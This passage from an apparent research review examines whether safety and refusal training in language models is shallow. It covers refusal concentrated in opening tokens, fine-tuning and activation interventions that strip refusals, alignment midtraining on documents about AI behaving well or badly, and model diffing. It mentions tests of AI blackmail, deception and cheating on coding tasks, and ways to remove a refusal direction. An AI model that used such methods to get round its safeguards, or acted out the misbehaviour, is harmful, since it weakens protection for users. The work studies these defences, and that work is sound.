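A small example shows how the signal can be concentrated in the opening tokens. Suppose half of a model's replies to some request are harmful, scored 1, and the other half are harmless, scored 0, so the variance of the score is 0.25. Suppose also that half the replies open with a refusal, and that 10% of those are harmful, compared with 90% of the rest. After the opening, $h$ is either 0.1 or 0.9, which has a variance of 0.16. The opening therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in harm, and all the later tokens share the other 36%. If every reply that opened with a refusal were harmless and every other reply were harmful, the opening would account for all of the variance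 and the later tokens would receive no signal.

Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however well developers run it. That holds only if the first few tokens fully determine whether the response is harmful, and the table above suggests they don't. After "I cannot", the Llama 2 base model still gave a harmful answer 16.4% of the time, so later tokens must have had some influence. Young's more general result fits the evidence better. It bounds the signal at each position by a multiple of the square root of the variance that position accounts for, so the signal fades but need not vanish.

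*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, each example raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.99 for a refusal opening at 1% and 0.05 for a later token at 95%. If the base model is already confident about how refusals continue, nearly all the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

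The formal proof assumes that this confidence approaches certainty. Lyu and colleagues checked this assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. The base models' average probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off nearer to 0.5 than to 1, so the average push at every later position is still about 0.5. The argument still holds if these pushes cancel out. For example, if half of all refusals continue with one word and half with another, a model that gives each word a 50% probability is pushed equally in both directions and has nothing left to learn at that position.

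Preference data may add to the problem. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies mostly in their early tokens. A reward model trained on such pairs could judge answers largely by how they begin.

### Training refusals to go deeper

If the shortcut exists because the training data contains no harmful openings, developers can add some. Qi and colleagues built examples that begin with a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, then switch to a refusal. Human annotators would be unlikely to write such incoherent text. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these cases. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To protect the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own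 earlier replies.

The model's divergence from the base model on later tokens increased substantially. Attacks also succeeded less often, with the success rate of one type falling from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shallow refusals are therefore a product of the usual training data, and developers can largely correct them with a few hundred unusual examples.

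But a rise in late divergence is not enough to show that safety training has gone deeper. Young points out that a network uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the opening will also change the probabilities later. In Young's analysis, these incidental changes are unrelated to harm. A proper test would measure how likely the model is to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. The attack tests by Qi and colleagues come close to this.

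Bach and colleagues found some evidence that the later differences aren't all incidental. While Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token that was more likely under the base model, in proportion to the gap between the two models. In a test designed to get past the refusal opening, the rate of harmful answers dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on other benchmarks changed by only a point or two. If the gap between the models had nothing to do with safety, widening it should not have had this effect. But the intervention was drastic, raising the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10 nats per token. It also acted on fairly early positions, where Young would expect some of the difference to matter.

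### Models that reason before they refuse

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so safety training can act on the reasoning as well as the answer. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses causal interventions to argue that refusals fail against disguised requests because models reject harmful prompts without much reasoning about them. Several 2026 methods therefore train a model to assess a request before deciding what to do.

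*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment, then a decision, and then a reply. The divergence between the models with and without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Refusal still depends heavily on one point in the text, the decision, though the model now does some relevant reasoning first.

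The divergence lasts longer in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for recognising harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping its reasoning and answer harmless and consistent with each other, and offering useful alternatives. On harmful requests, the divergence from the original model stayed high through the reasoning and the answer, but on general tasks it stayed very low. The original model was a reasoning model before this safety training, not a pretrained model, so the comparison measures only the last stage of post-training.

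Young's warning applies to this curve too. The method first teaches the model a fixed pattern for its reasoning, and this new pattern would keep the divergence high even if the model's judgement hadn't improved. The behavioural results are more convincing. In a 7-billion-weight model, the share of replies whose reasoning passed a safety benchmark rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, and the share with safe answers rose from 71.8% to 98.9%. Its score on a mathematics test barely changed. But refusals of harmless requests rose from about 5% to 22%.

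The claim that refusal training is a thin layer therefore holds best for chat models of the Llama 2 generation, and it describes how developers trained those models more than any limit on what post-training can change.

### A few tokens in every hundred

Mathematics is a different test, because a correct solution has no standard opening that could account for the gain. In May 2026, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, by Akgül and colleagues, compared four pairs of models, each made up of a Qwen base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Two of the pairs shared a base model. The researchers had each base model attempt the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they recorded which token the trained model would have ranked first.

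The two models disagreed at only 1.0–4.1% of positions. The trained model's favourite was nearly always among the base model's top five, and on average it ranked a little below second. The disagreements fell where the base model was unsure. To measure this, Akgül and colleagues used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p(t) \ln p(t)$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and 1.39 nats when four tokens are equally likely. Average entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high at the positions where the models disagreed as at the others. A natural interpretation is that these are forks in a solution, where the model could factorise an expression or expand it, for instance, and that reinforcement learning changed which way it goes.

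The paper slightly overstates its result. Its text reports no cases in which the trained model's top token fell outside the base model's top five, but its table lists such cases in all four pairs, at rates from 0.01% to 0.12%. The 4.1% in the text also seems to be the sum of 3.96% inside the top five and 0.12% outside it. At the highest rate, the base model ranked the trained model's choice sixth or lower for about one token in 830. This is rare, but one unexpected step can matter in a long solution.

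Changing a small percentage of tokens can also greatly change what the model writes. If disagreements were independent and occurred at 1% of positions, more than 99% of 500-token solutions would contain at least one, after which the two texts could develop quite differently. The count also leaves out changes in probability that don't change which token is most likely. It would include a token's fall from 51% to 49% if another token overtook it, but not a rise from 51% to 99%. People usually sample from the model's probabilities, so the rise would affect them more.

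Akgül and colleagues then tried to show that these few tokens cause the gain in accuracy. As the base model wrote a solution, they replaced its token with the trained model's most likely token wherever the two disagreed. The accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, as it had to, because both models always choose their most likely token and replacing every token on which they disagree reproduces the trained model's solution. The match therefore adds no evidence to the original count. Inserting random alternatives didn't improve accuracy, which is also unsurprising.

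A more informative version of the experiment inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. Everywhere else, it kept the base model's token, even where the trained model's differed. The insertions affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's in one of the four pairs, came close in another and improved greatly on the base model's in the other two. So most of the benefit seems to come from tokens where the base model's entropy was high, although the right choices still had to come from the trained model.

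### Copying the change into an adapter

To test how compact the change is, Akgül and colleagues attached a rank-32 adapter to the base model in each of the four pairs and trained it to reproduce the trained model's next-token probabilities on solutions to 100 problems. The adapters had 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base models, but all four adapted models matched the accuracy of the models they imitated when tested on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

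This supports the claim that post-training is thin, with two qualifications. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the adapter captured the entire change in the probabilities, although the paper concludes that it did. And the limit of 100 problems is less restrictive than it sounds, because the adapter could learn from the trained model's probabilities at every token, not just from one pass-or-fail score per attempt.

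The same paper therefore introduces ReasonMaxxer, a method meant to obtain the gain without a trained model to copy. It collects 20 attempts by the base model at each of 50 problems that the model solves only some of the time. Training then raises the probability of the tokens chosen at uncertain positions in correct attempts and lowers the probability of those chosen at uncertain positions in incorrect attempts. A penalty keeps the predictions at all other positions close to the base model's. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, ReasonMaxxer raised the MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimated cost was $4 for ReasonMaxxer and $200 for reinforcement learning.

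ReasonMaxxer uses the standard reinforcement learning update, but applies it to one fixed batch of attempts and only at selected tokens. The paper presents the result as proof that reinforcement learning isn't needed, but that depends partly on what counts as reinforcement learning. The result does show how little training these gains require. Because the method discards every problem that the base model never solves, it can't show whether longer training on such problems would produce changes of another kind, as it did with the Manufactoria puzzles.

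### The same outputs from different computations

Agreement between outputs is the wrong kind of evidence for the preserved-core claim. After the burglary request and the word "I", a base model might give "cannot" a high probability because replies to such requests often run that way on web forums, while a post-trained model might give it the same probability because its activations mark the request as harmful. The divergence at that token would be zero even though the two models reached that probability in different ways.

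A large divergence can come from either a small or a large change inside the model. Adding 6.8 to the score of a refusal's opening token after the last layer is enough on its own to raise that token's probability from 1% to 90%. Chen and colleagues' hybrid kept the base model's earlier layers and changed only the output layer, yet it had most of a chat model's safe behaviour. Training could also reach the same 90% by reorganising every layer.

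*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning, but doesn't treat this as proof that post-training affects only style or that the circuits for reasoning are unchanged. Shallow changes to outputs don't establish separability either. The finding that a few steps of further training can remove refusals is a different sort of evidence, about how later training undoes earlier training. To find out whether two models that choose the same token also compute it in the same way, researchers have to look at their activations, or swap layers between the models at the first token where they disagree.

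## How easily later training undoes earlier training

A little further training can remove most of an open model's refusals, sometimes even when the new training data is harmless. Many people conclude from this that safety training must be a separate layer on top of the base model.

The ease of removing refusals through later training doesn't by itself show that post-training is a thin, separable layer. Whether to help with a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no choice, and in older chat models it depends mostly on the first few words of the reply. Switching a model from refusing to helping takes very little information if it can already do both. To support the separability claim, studies would also have to show that the resulting model behaves like the original base model, that other learned behaviour is harder to remove by comparable training, and that nothing else changes along with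 the refusals.

### What remains when the refusals are gone

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained small base models towards a behaviour, such as giving safe answers or writing positive film reviews. They then trained them in the opposite direction until the behaviour returned to its starting level.

The retrained models still carried traces of the first round. In one run on safety data, the base version of Gemma 2 2B had a perplexity of about 4.0 on the text from that round. After the shortest first round and the second round that reversed it, the perplexity was 3.2, and with the longest first round it was 2.8. Similar text in the second round may explain part of the drop from 4.0 to 3.2, but the further drop to 2.8 is harder to explain that way, because all the retrained models had been through a second round. Models with a longer first round also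 relearned the behaviour faster. The second round therefore produced a third model that resembles the base model on one test.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that a chat model that had lost its refusals regained nearly all of them after very brief retraining. Fast relearning alone would be weaker evidence, because refusals are also quick to teach for the first time, as LIMA showed with 13 examples. The later result is convincing because it compares shorter and longer first rounds of training.

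### Other behaviour can vanish as quickly

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether sudden loss happens only with safety training. They invented biographies for 200,000 people and pretrained a small model on half of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. When they began training it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

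The model still stored the old facts but had lost the link between them and the questions. Zheng and colleagues showed this by briefly retraining the model on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half, which concerned facts that the retraining had not supplied. The model answered about 96% of these correctly, even after training on the new people had finished.

This partly supports the mask picture, since the facts from pretraining outlasted the question-answering skill from fine-tuning. But it also shows that a collapse in test scores is poor evidence that a model has lost what it learned. The fine-tuning was long, at 62,500 steps, though its learning rate was much lower than in pretraining.

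Further training can remove bad behaviour just as fast. Huang and colleagues made models broadly misaligned, then trained them on benign answers, and the misbehaviour dropped sharply within a few steps. If quick removal proved that good behaviour was only superficial, it would prove the same of this bad behaviour.

In a fairer comparison, the later training would directly target an ability from pretraining, such as arithmetic. Teaching a model to give wrong answers to sums would probably be quick too, but nobody would conclude from that that arithmetic was a thin layer.

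### What else changes

Further training also has side effects that the usual tests miss. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruct models on legal and medical data and measured how their other abilities and habits changed. After legal training, Qwen 3 Next 80B gained 0.4% on a standard test of knowledge and 0.7% on a standard test of instruction following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%.

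Thede and colleagues found that further training changed how well the models handled rephrased questions, how they answered by default and how consistent they stayed over several turns. Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, while DPO did less and could reverse some of it. The experiments weren't designed to remove refusals and used far more data than that requires, so a brief intervention may have smaller side effects. They do show that a model can pass the usual benchmarks after further training and still have changed in other ways.

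### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer the best-known theory of why safety training is fragile. They argue that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used much more data than safety training, and they call this tendency elasticity.

In this argument, a language model is a program for compressing text. A good predictor can store likely tokens in short codes, and a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The token "Paris" takes 0.15 bits if the model gave it a 90% chance and 6.6 bits if it gave it 1%. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so the best way to keep the total length short is to give priority to compressing the largest dataset.

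Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets together: a large one $D_1$, standing for pretraining, a smaller one $D_2$, standing for alignment, and a small new one $D_3$. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. They prove that as the new dataset grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

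where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". Compression of the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution over text, $P_{D_i}$ is the distribution of dataset $i$, and the size of the dataset corresponds to stiffness. For OLMo 3, $k$ is about 130, so if the formula applied to that model, further training would move it about 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data.

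The weak point is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. Real fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, so the pretraining text is no longer there to pull on anything. Whatever holds the model in place has to be in its weights already. The formula also ignores the order of training, although recent data might be expected to count for more. (Ji and colleagues themselves name a different theoretical limitation, their assumption about the statistical shape of the datasets.)

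### Testing the pull

Ji and colleagues first compared how hard it is to move a model backwards and forwards through fine-tuning. They saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models, then trained later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones and earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is consistent with a pull towards the pretrained model, but the later checkpoints had also had more training on similar text, which could lower their loss without any such pull.

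In the second experiment, the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. Models given more positive training wrote more positive reviews at first, but their reviews turned negative faster and ended up more negative. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpreted as the model nearing its pretrained state. They saw the same pattern when they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

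Part of this has a simpler explanation. Supervised training pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, so negative reviews change a very positive model more than a mildly positive one. The very positive model would therefore lose positivity faster even if pretraining had no pull on it, although this wouldn't explain why it ended up less positive than the other. Training on negative reviews also makes a model more negative whether or not it is returning to its original state. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

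Huang and colleagues reproduced the rapid return in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but their theory explains it without mentioning the size of the pretraining data. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, with only one token to choose, the rebound force is

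$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^{-})^2$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the probability of an aligned answer, $\pi^{-}$ is the probability of any other, and $\tilde\pi_i^{+}$ and $\tilde\pi_j^{-}$ are the probabilities of particular tokens within each group. A negative force makes aligned answers less likely.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same opening word, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten opening words. The force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If its refusals were also spread evenly over ten opening words, the force would be −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.08. So a model that always starts its refusals with the same word should stop refusing much more readily than one that varies the first word.

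To test this prediction, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. At matched levels of safety, the models trained on narrower sets lost their refusals faster during later training. This happened even when the later training had nothing to do with safety, which is better evidence of an internal tendency than a loss of refusals after training on opposite examples. The theory assumes limited supervised fine-tuning and may not hold for large-scale training or RLHF.

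Together, these experiments show that fine-tuned behaviour often reverts quickly. They don't show that it reverts because the pretraining dataset was larger.

### Teaching values before post-training

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues in describing what models learn in pretraining as far more robust than what they learn in fine-tuning. If that is right, developers should be able to make good behaviour last by teaching it in pretraining. But Ji and colleagues never taught the same behaviour at both stages to compare how long it lasted.

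In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried more directly to teach behaviour early. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, changing only what the data contained about AI. One version had an extra 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, another had 1% in which they behave badly, and a third had most discussion of AI filtered out. They then tested the models on thousands of short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

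| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, related scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The situations in the invented documents came from the related scenarios, not the new ones. Only the good examples, therefore, carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

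All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text, so the advantage survived post-training. But the model pretrained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which shows that post-training doesn't always preserve the models' original ranking.

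The timing results fit poorly with the elasticity formula. Tice and colleagues added documents to a finished base model in a short final stage, using about a tenth as many as when they spread them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining. The timing of the documents seems to have mattered at least as much as their number.

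Their post-training was a mild test of whether earlier training lasts, because little in it opposed what the models had already learned. It included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than the power-seeking and deception in the scenarios.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a harder test. The researchers trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same invented documents (about 340 million tokens). One copy's documents showed good behaviour, another's showed bad behaviour, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

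On the scenarios from the earlier study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On five of seven more realistic chat tests, the models trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same. Training on good behaviour helped on a blackmail test, but the model trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, such as coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating.

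The documents therefore had an effect that lasted through post-training, but mainly in situations that resembled the documents. On every chat test, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. It also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few.

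Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training opposes earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

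Replacing 164 of those assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was for following rules over profit. The other 98% of the assignments gave no information about which motive to follow, so this is a less extreme case of a little later training defeating a lot of earlier training than it appears.

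In the reverse experiment, Baines and colleagues taught the model to prefer low prices, and 2% of contrary examples reduced that preference from 92% to 46%. The smaller fall might reflect a bias towards profit learned in ordinary pretraining, but most conditions had only one training run. In a separate Gemma 4 experiment, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. As with the Nemotron model that lost most of its resistance to blackmail during supervised fine-tuning, what a model learned early can remain in its weights without determining how it behaves.

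### Making safety training last

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can protect refusals during the training itself. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, calculate two gradients at each step, one for the customer's task and one for keeping the model's predictions on a small set of safety examples close to the original's. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient:

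$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\; g_{\text{safe}}$$

For example, if the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the task gradient is (3, −1), the corrected task gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns the task, but the task gradient no longer directly opposes the safety gradient. The method then adds the safety gradient.

In tests where some of the customer's data was harmful, undefended models gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful requests on average. Four older defences reduced this to between 12% and 33%. SafeGrad reduced it to 4.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. The older defences weakened as the share of harmful data grew. For one that mixes in safety examples, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.1% at the lowest share to 37.5% at the highest, while SafeGrad's rate stayed below 5%.

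Yi and colleagues found that the two gradients were almost perpendicular when the data was entirely harmless. Learning an ordinary task therefore needn't work directly against refusals, and such a conflict probably isn't why harmless training sometimes weakens them.

Another defence is to freeze part of the network. In the biography experiment, freezing the lower layers raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, though more than half of the original performance was still lost. The other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

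These defences work only if the person doing the training uses them. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it without these defences, so for open models the protection has to be in the weights already. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) puts it there by pretraining on data that includes refusals and explanations of why some content is harmful, and warns that instruction tuning alone gives a false sense of safety.

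*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when safety data entered the pretraining of models with 1.7 billion weights. Under ordinary sampling, introducing it after 20% of pretraining worked well both before and after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The base model that saw only harmless text was the least safe. As in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, showing a model how to handle harmful material worked better than leaving that material out.

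*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports the strongest result of this kind. Its models learned during pretraining to reflect on whether a text is safe, and after fine-tuning on harmless data they complied with almost no harmful requests. But the researchers mixed a few of the model's original fine-tuning examples into the new data and changed the prompt so that each reply began with a safety reflection, two steps that someone trying to remove the refusals would not take.

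## Which internal features survive post-training and which are new

Tests of behaviour often can't show what has changed inside a network, so researchers also compare activations in the base and post-trained models to find which concepts both represent and which only one does.

### Concepts as directions

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. Researchers have found directions for whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful and what kind of character the model is playing.

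The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract two averages. For refusal, researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones, record the activation $h$ at the same layer and position each time, and compute

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

If each activation had only two numbers, and these averaged (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, $r$ would be the difference between the averages, (2, 0). Only the first number would then separate the two kinds of request.

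Comparing directions between the base and post-trained models makes sense because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the post-trained model starts with the same coordinates. Two models pretrained separately could use unrelated directions for the same concept.

The quickest comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even a modest value is far from chance. A more demanding test uses one model's direction as a probe on the other model's activations. Researchers can also intervene, adding the direction to the other model's activations as it runs or removing it with

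$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{T} h)$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If an intervention changes the output in the expected way, the model's later layers must respond to that direction, which a successful probe can't show.

### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares base and post-trained models on four subjects. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in base, developer's instruct and supervised fine-tuning-only versions. The refusal experiments also used small Qwen and Gemma models, and the confidence experiments also used Llama 2 7B.

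To find where a model handles facts, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one activation with the matching one from the true statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the relevant information sits. For Llama, the maps for the base and instruct models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

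That number overstates how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so large parts of both match automatically. At individual points, the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some agreement is also inevitable, because the two statements differ only in the city, and any model that answers correctly has to carry that difference to the end of the text. Still, the layers where this happens stayed mostly the same, even though they could have changed.

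The truthfulness direction gives stronger evidence of continuity between the base and instruct models. A probe trained on the base model's activations could classify statements as true or false from the instruct model's activations about as well as the instruct model's own probe. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 95.9% of the time, against 94.7% for the instruct model's own, and on five other topics the gap was never more than 3.8 points. The base model's direction also worked as well as the instruct model's own for flipping the instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". This is about as close as the literature comes to showing that a feature survives post-training intact, though the task was to label simple, unambiguous statements after four worked examples.

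Refusal was different. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained versions. Du and colleagues then tried each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to the Llama models, counting answers that opened with phrases such as "I can't":

| Model | Direction used | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
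|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Its own | 17% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned only | None | 99% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned only | Its own | 79% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned only | Base model's | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Fine-tuned model's | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base model's | 95% | 8% |

The paper concludes that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version generally doesn't transfer. This is clearly right for the instruct model but too strong for the fine-tuned model, because adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing that direction had no effect, but removing the fine-tuned model's own direction also had little effect.

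The base model's direction may also mostly represent harmful topics rather than refusal, because the method contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. In the instruct model, that contrast nearly matches the one between refusals and answers, but the base model answered 79% of the harmful requests. A low cosine similarity between the two models' directions might therefore reflect a comparison of two different concepts rather than a change in how the model represents one concept.

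The refusal direction from the fine-tuned Llama also worked well on Meta's instruct model, even though the fine-tuned Llama comes from a separate project, Tulu 3, which started from the same base model but used its own data. This suggests that post-training built on something already in the base model, because two independent rounds of post-training are more likely to arrive at compatible directions if the base model already favoured them.

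Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models refuse some harmful requests too. According to Du and colleagues, that work also showed that an instruct model's refusal direction takes effect in the base model, so the base model's later layers must already be able to turn such an activation into a refusal. Qi and colleagues similarly found that a base model given the words "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse. These results suggest that post-training mainly changed what triggers a refusal.

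The fourth subject was confidence, since post-trained models tend to be more overconfident than base models. Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that scale all the token scores up or down with little effect on their order. They found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. However, they identified the neurons by their output weights, which post-training barely changes, and didn't measure how strongly the neurons fire. The same neurons could therefore still behave differently after post-training.

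### One dictionary for two models

These studies, like other early work, can find only the changes that someone thought to look for. In 2024 Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the base model's existing mechanism for entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things mentioned in a text. Lee and colleagues found that DPO training against toxic language left the model's toxicity-promoting vectors in place, and that the model learned many small offsets that bypassed them. Both results support the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing parts of the model, but each covers only one narrow ability or behaviour.

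A broader search needs a list of everything a model represents. Models seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving concepts overlapping directions and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to undo this overlap. It learns a long dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary learned from a base model could usually also reconstruct the chat model's activations. But this dictionary can't show what the chat model has added, because it has no entries for new concepts.

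Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that learns one dictionary from both models. Researchers run the two models on the same text and record both activations at the same layer. An encoder reads the pair and gives each feature $j$ a single strength $f_j$, which is usually zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations separately:

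$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's directions in the two models, and the $b$ terms are constants. Training reduces the errors in both reconstructions, plus a penalty that keeps the descriptions short:

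$$\sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

The lengths of the two vectors show how much each model uses the feature. Researchers summarise them as

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A feature whose base and chat vectors are equally long scores 0.5. The score is 0.75 if the chat vector is twice as long as the base vector, and 1 if the base vector has zero length.

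When Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to a base model and its fine-tuned version, the features seemed to fall cleanly into three groups: those shared by both models, those found only in the base model and those found only in the fine-tuned one. They called the results very preliminary and said they didn't understand many of the features.

In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues described two oddities in small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Features exclusive to one model fired at about ten times the rate of shared ones, often on seemingly unrelated texts. There were also nearly as many base-only features as chat-only ones, which is strange if post-training mainly adds features. One explanation they consider is that a feature changed slightly. Suppose the base model has a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and in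 the fine-tuned model the same feature also responds to the harmful request itself. The dictionary might then list it twice, as a base-only feature and as a chat-only one.

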